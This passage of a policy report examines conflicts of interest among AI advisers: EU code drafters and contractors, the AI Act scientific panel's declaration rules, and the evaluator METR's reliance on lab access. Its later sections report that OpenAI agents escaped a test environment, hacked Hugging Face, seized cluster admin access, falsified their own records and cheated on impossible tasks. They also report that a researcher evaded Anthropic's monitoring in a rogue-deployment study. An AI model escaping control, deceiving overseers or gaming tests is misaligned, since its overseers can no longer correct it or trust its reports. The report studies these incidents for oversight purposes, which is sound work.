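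Most of the drafters worked at universities. Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. The Commission published the drafters' names, but it is unclear whether it paid them or what interests they declared. Readers can use a drafter's name and employer to find a foundation's grants, but not to find shares or consulting fees. The experts who now advise on enforcing the same rules file declarations of interests, so asking the Commission to publish the drafters' declarations would have been a modest request.

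During the drafting, companies that develop general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counted fifteen American companies among those invited, nearly half the total, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some 350 other organisations had to submit questions through an online tool, where participants voted for the ones they wanted answered. In meetings they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials had promised to share minutes of the companies' workshops but never did. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-speech organisation Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

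A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that no one had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had taken part through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with a series of workshops for one kind of participant. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the number of organisations, since developers made up less than a tenth of the participants, but an hour of conversation with a drafter gives a participant more influence than a great many emojis.

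There was a reasonable case for the separate workshops, because only the developers know in detail how they test a model and what a new duty would cost them, and drafters who never asked them would write bad rules. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Withholding the minutes is much harder to defend. If a company told the drafters that a test was impossible, an academic in another working group might have known otherwise but would never have seen the claim.

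### The contractors and the Ombudsman

The Commission's AI Office, which oversaw the work, also used an existing contract to hire help from two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and from CEPS, the think tank where Renda worked. Renda had since led a CEPS study for the Commission on the likely impact of the Act, so CEPS had links to the law at three stages. Corporate Europe Observatory is the source for the ties listed in the table.

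| Contractor | Ties to companies that provide general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Wavestone (France) | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024; it also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business |
| Intellera (Italy) | Accenture, which bought it in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia |
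| CEPS (Belgium), a nonprofit | Its corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft |

CEPS charged corporate members between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, so the five companies together paid between €75,000 and €150,000. Membership included "input on CEPS research priorities", which matters more than the sum. A think tank that gives its members a say in what it studies can still report its findings honestly, but its independence is harder to defend when it helps a public body handle those members' arguments.

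Earlier press reports had said that Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. That may be literally true if the French companies that adopted Copilot paid Wavestone, but Wavestone would still earn more as Microsoft sold more. It also advised companies on how to comply with the AI Act, and a demanding code would bring it more of that work. These interests conflict with each other, as Ruth Hallam's interests in audits and model access do.

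Insiders said the contractors dealt with participants, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that went to the drafters. The contractors did not draft the code themselves, but thirteen drafters can't easily read everything that a thousand participants send, and whoever writes the summary decides which objections look common or serious. Wavestone would not say which tasks it had performed, citing the privacy of its customer, the Commission.

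EU procurement law requires the Commission to reject a bidder whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work independently and impartially. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the Commission stated in the tender for this contract that the entities involved "must not be subject to conflicting interests", and asked bidders to say whether they had any. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict rules for the European Parliament, thought the ties did not automatically amount to a conflict in the legal sense. He wanted to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

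The contractors' commercial relationships were a conflict of interest under the definition used in medicine and science advice. Finding out whether the conflict affected their work would require comparing their summaries with the original comments. The two campaign groups did not have the summaries.

The groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, for 4 June 2025. There were precedents:

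- In 2020 the European Ombudsman examined a contract for BlackRock, an investment company, to study how EU banking rules should treat environmental and social goals. Emily O'Reilly, who then held the post, said officials should have asked about the company's motives and its exceptionally low bid.
- The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns* (2023) covers a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy. The Commission ended that contract because people might think the result biased.

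The second case shows that the Commission can drop a contractor over a mere risk. It had less reason to act quickly in 2025, when the code was five weeks from publication.

The Commission had not answered the groups' questions when they published their report, and Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that it still had not in June. Regnier's denial concerned a separate matter, companies' access to the drafters. The complaint seems to have had no public outcome. The sections on integrity and contracts in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* do not mention it. It was also not among the three AI inquiries that Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, described in spring 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. It is unclear whether she rejected the complaint, settled it quietly or never opened an inquiry.

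Corporate Europe Observatory had more success with a complaint about technical standards for the AI Act. The private bodies that write these standards don't have to reveal who works on them and don't publish minutes. In November 2026 Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission is free to decline because an ombudsman can only make recommendations.

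### Too soft or too strict?

The second draft of the code separated risks that companies must look for, such as help with nuclear weapons or a loss of human oversight, from risks they need only consider. Google and Microsoft both asked for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional list, using identical words in confidential papers to EU governments that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft moved it there. That draft also softened the copyright chapter, replacing a duty to check that other people's datasets were lawful with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

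In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Their objection was partly constitutional. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner in charge, cites rulings by the EU's top court that only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject. In July a cross-party group complained again, this time about the "last-minute removal" of provisions on public transparency (Bertuzzi, 2025).

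Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft said the requirements went beyond the Act, and the US government sent a letter calling the code excessively burdensome. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, and eight days later Meta refused to sign it, according to Khayat's *AI Act*. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

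Attacks from both sides do not prove that the experts were independent, because the two sides were often attacking different parts of the text. Drafters could have given way on discrimination and copyright while holding firm on catastrophic risks, and the third draft looks rather as if they did.

If the drafters did give way, they needn't have had a personal interest in doing so. The code is voluntary and would have been useless if no large company had signed it. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials therefore had to offer the companies "enough to get them to sign". Declarations of interests from every drafter would not have reduced that pressure, because it came from the design of the law. The EU could have reduced it by making the code's measures compulsory, or by making the alternative to signing clearly more burdensome.

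The charge of overreach, if true, would suggest that the drafters put their own convictions ahead of the law they were supposed to explain. The process partly guarded against such bias by requiring approval from both the Commission and a board of national governments. But the companies making the charge would have to pay for compliance, and the text had already changed in their favor on several points when they made it.

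The same convictions make the charge of deference harder to prove. Bengio and several of his colleagues had long worked on extreme risks, so they might have kept those on the compulsory list and moved discrimination off it without any prompting from Google. The matching papers and the third draft show that the companies got what they wanted, but not why. A fairer test would count the requests that the drafters refused as well as those they granted, for both companies and campaign groups. The companies' own papers would be the place to start, though lobbyists rarely publish lists of the requests that were refused.

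Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament and signed the March protest, eventually joined his colleague Michael McNamara in welcoming the finished code as a "compromise" and a first layer of protection, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Ombudswoman Anjinho, an outsider, later examined the narrow question of whether the code fell short of the Act on reporting the energy that models consume, which she could do without guessing at anyone's motives. She closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

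## The EU scientific panel and its declarations of interests

The Commission refused to release the declarations of interests from its 2018 expert group. But Article 68 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a public declaration from every member of the scientific panel that now helps to enforce the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports that the panel's 60 experts were appointed on 1 June 2026. Some of them come from the AI safety nonprofits that have also advised legislators in California and Washington.

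### What the panel can do

The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, including how to test them and which ones pose a "systemic risk", a classification that carries the heaviest duties. It also helps national authorities on request. Its strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model's risks.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel can't fine anyone, but it can issue an alert if more than half its members, at least 31 of 60, vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to close the alert or use its own powers, such as demanding documents or evaluating the model.

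The expert leading a task can see a company's confidential documents only if a third of the panel backs the request and the AI Office agrees that it is necessary and proportionate. Only the lead expert and up to two contributors may read what the company sends, so a conflict of interest in one of them could matter a great deal.

The panel's first known contribution to enforcement followed a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI models that had escaped their developers' control. Members contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, and whether any had affected the EU.

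### Who counts as independent

Members must be independent of every "provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models. The regulation defines independence narrowly. During the two-year term, a member may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) used the same test for applicants, as of the day they applied. Someone who left a lab on a Friday could therefore have applied by the deadline that Sunday, 14 September 2025.

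"Provider" covers any company that sells an AI tool under its own name, so the rule excludes a programmer at a small firm that makes software for sorting job applications, but it doesn't automatically exclude someone who has just left OpenAI and kept the shares. Its effect on evaluators is unclear. If an evaluator signs an access agreement with a lab, the contract is between the two organisations, so on a literal reading the evaluator's staff could still join the panel.

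The declaration deals with everything else. Applicants must list the following ties from the past five years to companies or nonprofits with an interest in the panel's field:

- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts
- a part in an organisation's decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with voting rights
- research support for the applicant or the applicant's research institution, including help other than money
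- expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in a legislative, regulatory or court process, and posts in which the applicant represented interests

They must also declare any current holding in a company that is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes. The declaration also covers patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child.

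The declaration form would reveal more about Ruth Hallam, the invented evaluator, than almost any rule for legislative advisers would. She would have to declare her shares in lab B, her old job there and probably her husband's job at lab C. Her employer's free access to lab A's models should count as non-monetary support. A foundation's grant to her employer should count too, but a personal gift from the foundation's donor might not, because the question covers support from a "legal entity or other body". She would not have to find out whether a foundation's donors own lab shares. The form also has no column for amounts, so holdings of €15,000 and €15 million may look the same.

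Commission officials decide whether a declared interest is a conflict by considering whether it may compromise the applicant's independence or whether people could reasonably think it does. This test is broader than that of the American medical committee that defined conflicts of interest in 2009, which was wary of judging by appearances. If officials find a conflict, they must either reject the applicant or impose restrictions, such as keeping the person out of drafting, discussions or votes. Members must promptly report any change in their interests. The Commission may dismiss members who break the rules and choose replacements from a reserve list.

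The Commission must publish declarations "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, had asked for a two-week deadline. More importantly, the regulation's list of documents for publication omits the Commission's assessments of conflicts and the restrictions it imposes. A reader could learn that a member owns shares in a lab without learning whether that member left the room when the panel discussed the lab.

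The Commission also tells applicants that it will ask search engines not to list the forms and will keep them online only while the member serves. This gives the relatives named in the forms some privacy but makes the forms harder for journalists to find.

### The Irish objection and the Hopveus case

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, had asked the Commission for something stricter in September 2024, six months before the final regulation. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan objected to the Act's instruction to "actively manage" conflicts. They argued that AI companies had spent so much on think tanks and academics that nobody could manage the resulting conflicts, and that the Commission should appoint only people who had no conflicts. Experts with conflicts could join the advisory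 forum, a separate body that includes industry and civil society.

ICCL was less convincing about where to find 60 such people. Shrishak and Ryan quoted an American antitrust official who thought it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". They then assured the Commission that it would have little difficulty finding them, because the Commission and the member states already fund the best academics. But academics who receive public funding can also take money from companies.

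They gave a stronger legal warning, predicting that AI companies would successfully challenge decisions based on advice from a panel that was not objectively impartial. They cited a pharmaceutical ruling from that March.

The case concerned Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence made by the French company D & A Pharma. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave a negative opinion in 2019. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee consulted outside experts before giving a second negative opinion. The Commission refused to authorise the drug in July 2020. One of the experts was leading a clinical trial of AD 04, another company's treatment for alcohol dependence.

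A lower EU court dismissed the company's challenge. Its judges reasoned that the company had not shown actual bias, that the experts had given their opinion as a group, and that the two drugs were not rivals. AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less, and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop.

In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected all three arguments. It held that an EU body must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias, whatever the expert did, and noted that a company could hardly prove what an expert had said in a confidential meeting. A collective opinion doesn't remove doubt about one expert's bias, because even an ordinary member can sway the others. The lower court should also have considered that a patient might switch between the two drugs as symptoms changed.

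The judges accepted that the need for expertise can justify relaxing restrictions somewhat, but an agency can't use the wish for a large pool of experts as a pretext for weak ones. Letting this expert join the discussion and leave before the vote would not have been enough, since the sponsor of AD 04 stood to gain if Hopveus failed.

The court annulled the Commission's refusal nearly four years after the decision. Besides the conflict, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024) identifies another defect, EMA's failure to consult its standing advisory group on psychiatry. The ruling did not establish that Hopveus worked. Citeline's *Conflicts Of Interest Delay Leqembi's EU Approval* describes how the ruling also delayed a decision on a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

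The final rules for the AI panel met ICCL's objection only in part. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that the rules on conflicts of interest had changed significantly from the draft. The adopted text bars panel members from holding current jobs or contracts with providers, as ICCL wanted. It leaves past jobs, shares and grants to be managed case by case, which ICCL had called impossible.

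A court might not treat the AI panel as it treated EMA's experts. The AI Office makes its own decision after an alert, and a judge might consider a charity's research grant a much weaker interest than a rival company's clinical trial. But in the EMA case, the court considered whether advice had a "potentially decisive influence", and confidential work by three experts could easily have such influence. A company facing a large fine would also have good reason to read the published declarations closely.

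### The sixty members

The European Commission's website lists the panel's members and their nationalities, and provides a single file with their biographies and declarations. Most members work in universities, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

Nationality rules narrowed the choice of members. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country in this group may have more than three. Eleven of the 60 members are from elsewhere, one fewer than the rules allow. Zenner, who worked on the AI Act for a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* for putting expertise ahead of the wishes of national governments.

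Announcements by three employers identify seven of the panel's 60 members. The University of Cambridge names three of its academics, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems names three of its researchers, and CAIS (2026), an AI safety nonprofit, names its research scientist Mantas Mazeika. One in seven is weak evidence about the share of nonprofit employees among the other 53, because the sample is small and includes only people whose employers chose to publicise the appointment. ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, counts ten panel members as its own, which confirms the strong academic presence.

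Members' careers add more ties:

| Member | Tie |
|---|---|
| Mantas Mazeika | Works at CAIS, a past grantee of Open Philanthropy |
| Markus Anderljung | Was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, another grantee, when he helped draft the code of practice |
| Adam Gleave | Co-founded FAR AI, which supported SB 1047 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Co-founded Apollo Research, an evaluator |
| Miles Brundage | Worked at OpenAI until October 2024 |
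| Jacob Hilton | Formerly a researcher at OpenAI |

At least four of the panel's 60 members hold or have held posts at AI safety organisations, and at least two have worked for an AI lab. None of these ties breaks the panel's rules. Readers need the declarations to find out which of the academics have research funding from AI companies, because the names and announcements don't show this.

Mazeika's position would be hard for the Commission to classify. CAIS, his employer, issued its statement against Anthropic five days before the panel's second regular meeting, in November 2026. By the time the Commission reported on that meeting, members had contributed to the questions for Anthropic. His employer's opinion looks like a bias rather than a financial interest, but CAIS also has indirect ties to Anthropic's early investors and, through Dan Hendrycks, to its competitor xAI. Nothing suggests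 that Mazeika wrote any of the questions or that these ties affected them. Still, it would be prudent to keep him out of work that singles out Anthropic, and to say so publicly.

In September 2026, Ahmed reported that a separate UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*).

### The food-safety comparison

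The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on matters such as pesticides and genetically modified crops, and has managed experts' interests for more than 20 years. Its current policy, summarised in a factsheet (EFSA, 2024), is much stricter than the AI panel's.

| Tie | AI panel | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at a regulated company | Excluded | Excluded |
| Similar job that ended a year ago | Declared, then assessed | Generally excluded for two years if it overlaps with the expert's work |
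| Shares in an affected company | Declared above €10,000, then assessed | Excluded |
| Job at a campaigning nonprofit | Declared, then assessed | Excluded |
| Research money from companies | Declared, then assessed | No more than 25% of the expert's research budget, if related to EFSA's work |

EFSA's experts must also declare how much of their annual earnings comes from their interests. The AI panel's form does not require this. Chairs and vice-chairs faced a longer wait of five years under the rules in a December 2023 EFSA board paper.

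Under EFSA's rules, the AI panel would lose some of its most relevant members. Brundage left OpenAI about 19 months before the Commission appointed him, so a two-year wait could have kept him out. The ban on nonprofit staff would exclude Mazeika. These losses would probably do more harm in AI than in food safety, because labs change their methods so quickly that someone who left one two years ago may no longer know how it tests its models. Much of the remaining expertise is at evaluators and safety nonprofits.

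Strict rules haven't ended the arguments about EFSA either. Testbiotech's *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* accuses the authority of giving developers of genetically engineered plants, and "pro-GE activists", too much influence over risk assessment. Testbiotech campaigns on this subject. Its complaint about activists concerns their opinions as well as their money, so no limit on shares or grants would resolve it.

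The AI panel could get some of the labs' knowledge without appointing people who have just left them. Three members can ask for a hearing with outside experts, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. A lab engineer could explain a testing method at a hearing without having a vote. Hearings work better for specific technical questions than for noticing what a company has left out, where a former employee is most useful.

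Admitting people with conflicts and then restricting them also has a drawback that EFSA's approach avoids. An alert needs a majority of the panel's members, apparently including those who can't vote, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If 15 of the 60 members had to abstain on an alert about one lab, it would still need 31 votes, or 69% of the remaining 45. The draft regulation had required a larger majority, which the Future of Life Institute objected was too high. The Commission lowered the requirement to a simple majority, but if many members were restricted, an alert could again need about as large a share of the eligible votes as the draft had required.

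## METR: advice from an evaluator that depends on lab access

Besides its scientific panel, the European AI Office gets technical advice from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. METR has a contract to help the office assess the risk of people losing control of AI systems. It also advises American lawmakers. On 30 September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR refuses money from AI companies, but it can study their most advanced models only if the companies give it access.

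### How legislators meet METR

The Senate held its hearing after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear. METR, Painter's organisation, had spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the attack, so the senators depended on it for facts they might otherwise have demanded from the company.

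Painter told senators in written evidence that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Providing that information is the job of what Pielke calls a science arbiter. METR also has policy preferences. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR is one of the few organisations that could do that work, so it would gain access and influence from a rule requiring it, though not lab fees, which it refuses.

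Lawmakers also hear from METR in less public ways. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, spoke at a private Senate briefing in mid-September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. METR belongs to California's cybersecurity task force, and MATS's *Michael Chen* profiles a former METR policy staffer who is now a science adviser with California's state government. None of these settings requires anything like the EU panel's declaration of interests.

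### Testing the rules on money

METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading ones. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from the European contract.

METR's first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme based at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with RAND. METR's *Updates* reported on 14 August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is more than four times as much, though some of the money may arrive years later.

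The table applies METR's two rules to some of the supporters and channels that it names.

| Supporter or channel | Possible link to an AI company | Do the rules exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants | Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led the 2021 investment in Anthropic | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Its co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run Google and joined the same investment | No |
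| Individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm | The firm has invested in Anthropic | No |
| Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which run pooled funds | Lab employees could be among the donors | Only if an employee directs the gift to METR |
| Every.org, a donation website | Lab employees could use it | Yes, if METR finds out who they are |

The rules bar donations from AI companies and their current staff but not from shareholders. Some of METR's funders have invested in AI companies, though it is unclear how many still hold their shares. A senator who hears that METR takes no money from AI companies might reasonably assume that its funders have no stake in them. Tallinn's stake is a weak reason for METR to favour Anthropic, since METR has many other donors, but it merits disclosure more than most of what congressional witnesses must list.

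Pooled funds create a different gap. Suppose an Anthropic engineer gives $1 million to a pooled fund for AI safety, and the fund's managers decide to pass $100,000 of it to METR. METR could apparently accept the money, because the engineer neither gave it to METR nor directed it there. This gives METR some protection, since the engineer can't threaten to withdraw a gift that someone else controls. But if METR received a lot of money this way, it would still depend on the prosperity of a company it evaluates. As the rule is worded, a former Anthropic engineer could also give directly to METR while keeping all their Anthropic shares.

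Enforcing the ban on gifts from lab employees depends partly on the donors. METR's *Why donate?* recommends giving through Every.org, which it says passes donations on in unrestricted batches, and warns lab employees not to give. An employee who ignored the warning, or gave through a spouse, might be hard to catch.

AI labs give METR free tokens, the units by which they meter and charge for use of their models. METR relies on these tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, and it discloses the support voluntarily. The labs could end it at any time, but with $71 million in commitments METR could probably buy much of what it now gets free.

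### What the conflict policy promises

According to the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR gives the highest priority to making its assessments of companies "accurate and impartial". It promises to mitigate conflicts "where possible" and to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports on those assessments.

METR's pledge of accuracy and impartiality identifies the primary interest that Thompson's definition requires. The other two promises are meant to cover how METR would handle a threat to that interest.

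Mitigation "where possible" leaves METR to judge what is possible. METR refuses labs' money and can operate without it, but it needs their cooperation because only a lab can supply its own unreleased models. Refusing the money is sensible, but it removes the conflict that was easier to remove and leaves the larger one, METR's dependence on access.

The disclosure promise is the most useful to outsiders because they can check whether METR keeps it. But it applies to written assessments of companies, and a legislator may get METR's advice in a meeting or phone call without reading one. METR could mostly fix this by including the same disclosures in testimony and briefings.

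METR's confidentiality rules, however, limit what its staff can say about labs. METR classifies information, including its funding and its relationships with labs, into six levels of secrecy. It advises staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, since that would help others infer what it does have access to.

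These rules are reasonable, because no lab would give access to an evaluator that revealed details of its unreleased products. But they can also keep staff from telling legislators something important. If a senator asked which lab had refused to let METR test a model, a careful employee might have to decline to answer, even though the senator could need to know about the lab's refusal. Painter can give honest evidence but may have to leave out some of what his colleagues have learned.

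### What the labs control

In its early years, METR had no guaranteed lab access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, which gave METR some non-public access and computing credits. METR wrote then that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and that it did not yet have any.

By 2026, METR had lawyers negotiating agreements. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on the terms for a study of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether agents working inside a lab could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

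The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning, and private information about how the companies use and monitor agents. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR released, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

A lab could therefore influence the public account without disputing any of METR's conclusions, by declining to take part, choosing what to share, or withholding permission to publish. Some of the evidence about misbehaving agents came from incidents that companies had reported privately to METR, so a lab that kept thorough records and shared them would look worse than one that had never looked for incidents.

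METR addresses the problem of withheld evidence with a short statement at the front of the report that, apart from cases noted in the text, no company had redacted further information important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they learn more from it than from a report with undisclosed redactions, and signing a false statement would damage METR's reputation. The statement covers only what METR saw, so it doesn't protect against a lab withholding evidence from METR.

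The labs allowed METR to report some embarrassing findings, and the mix of its conclusions shows little sign of company censorship. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, played a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. More reassuringly, METR also concluded that agents could not yet hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

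METR also writes for its supporters, whose interests may differ from the labs'. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for them, for example, calls the study "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". METR's donors tend to worry about losing control of AI, and they might be more willing to fund alarming results than dull ones. METR shares their worry, since its stated mission is to help the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes". This shared worry is a bias that researchers who think loss of control is unlikely can't easily correct, because the labs' agreements with METR don't give those researchers access to the same evidence.

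### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's review of the Hugging Face attack shows its dependence on access more clearly, because METR published most of the terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free credits for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. They used about $400,000 worth, equal to 0.6% of the commitments METR announced that month.

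On 28 July, METR published a description of what a proper investigation would need, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. The investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. They could request data and interview staff, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

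OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and reasoned. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of the agents' messages to each other, which arrived late on the last day. They told OpenAI in their draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from this.

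OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. Afterwards METR warned that its transcripts probably covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI ran a similar check, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators to return on 15 and 16 August. They then received a much larger set, selected by a simple search, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. METR estimated that these covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board in the week of the attack.

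The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the last one that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If METR had accepted the original two days, it would have published a thinner and less alarming report, and readers would have had trouble noticing what was missing. METR's only real leverage seems to have been its freedom to write that the data were incomplete. OpenAI may also have wanted a better investigation, since its own was still under way.

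The three investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. They therefore depended on a model built by the company under investigation, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, though they saw no specific case of it.

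OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general account of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, and METR changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response.

In a footnote to the report, the investigators described the effect of a conflict more frankly than any other adviser in these cases. They wrote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were aware a harsh experience might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again. They admitted that this had "impacted judgment calls" while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

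For most of the advisers in earlier cases, such as Dan Hendrycks or the Horizon fellows, the public has evidence of a tie but little evidence of its effect. METR reported an effect itself. The effect appears to have been modest, and it concerned presentation more than conclusions, but nobody outside METR and OpenAI can compare the drafts. Some critics will treat the footnote as an admission of wrongdoing, and it would be a pity if that led other evaluators to leave out similar disclosures.

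### Did OpenAI dictate the terms?

In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited The New York Times for the charge that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit", allowed data from only one week and restricted other access. He asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and gave Altman until 24 September to reply.

He was right about the week. OpenAI set the official period at 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose the closing date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. That date suits a study of the attack but is a poor choice for a study of what OpenAI's agents had been doing, because they had used unauthorised message boards since May.

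The closing date also excluded an episode that OpenAI had more reason to worry about. OpenAI's report acknowledged that the agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that outsiders know little about what happened next. Its author discloses at the start that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

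"Dictated" is less accurate for the questions the investigators could ask, since six of the seven closely matched questions METR had proposed in its July article. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR found that many of the test's tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was fair and the answer was true, but the answer also spread some of the blame. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and remedies. A legislator considering liability or compulsory safeguards would need to know about all of these.

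Blumenthal had an interest in making the charge, since the letter promotes his bill to require independent audits. But people with no bill to promote made similar complaints. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that everyone known to have examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups like METR.

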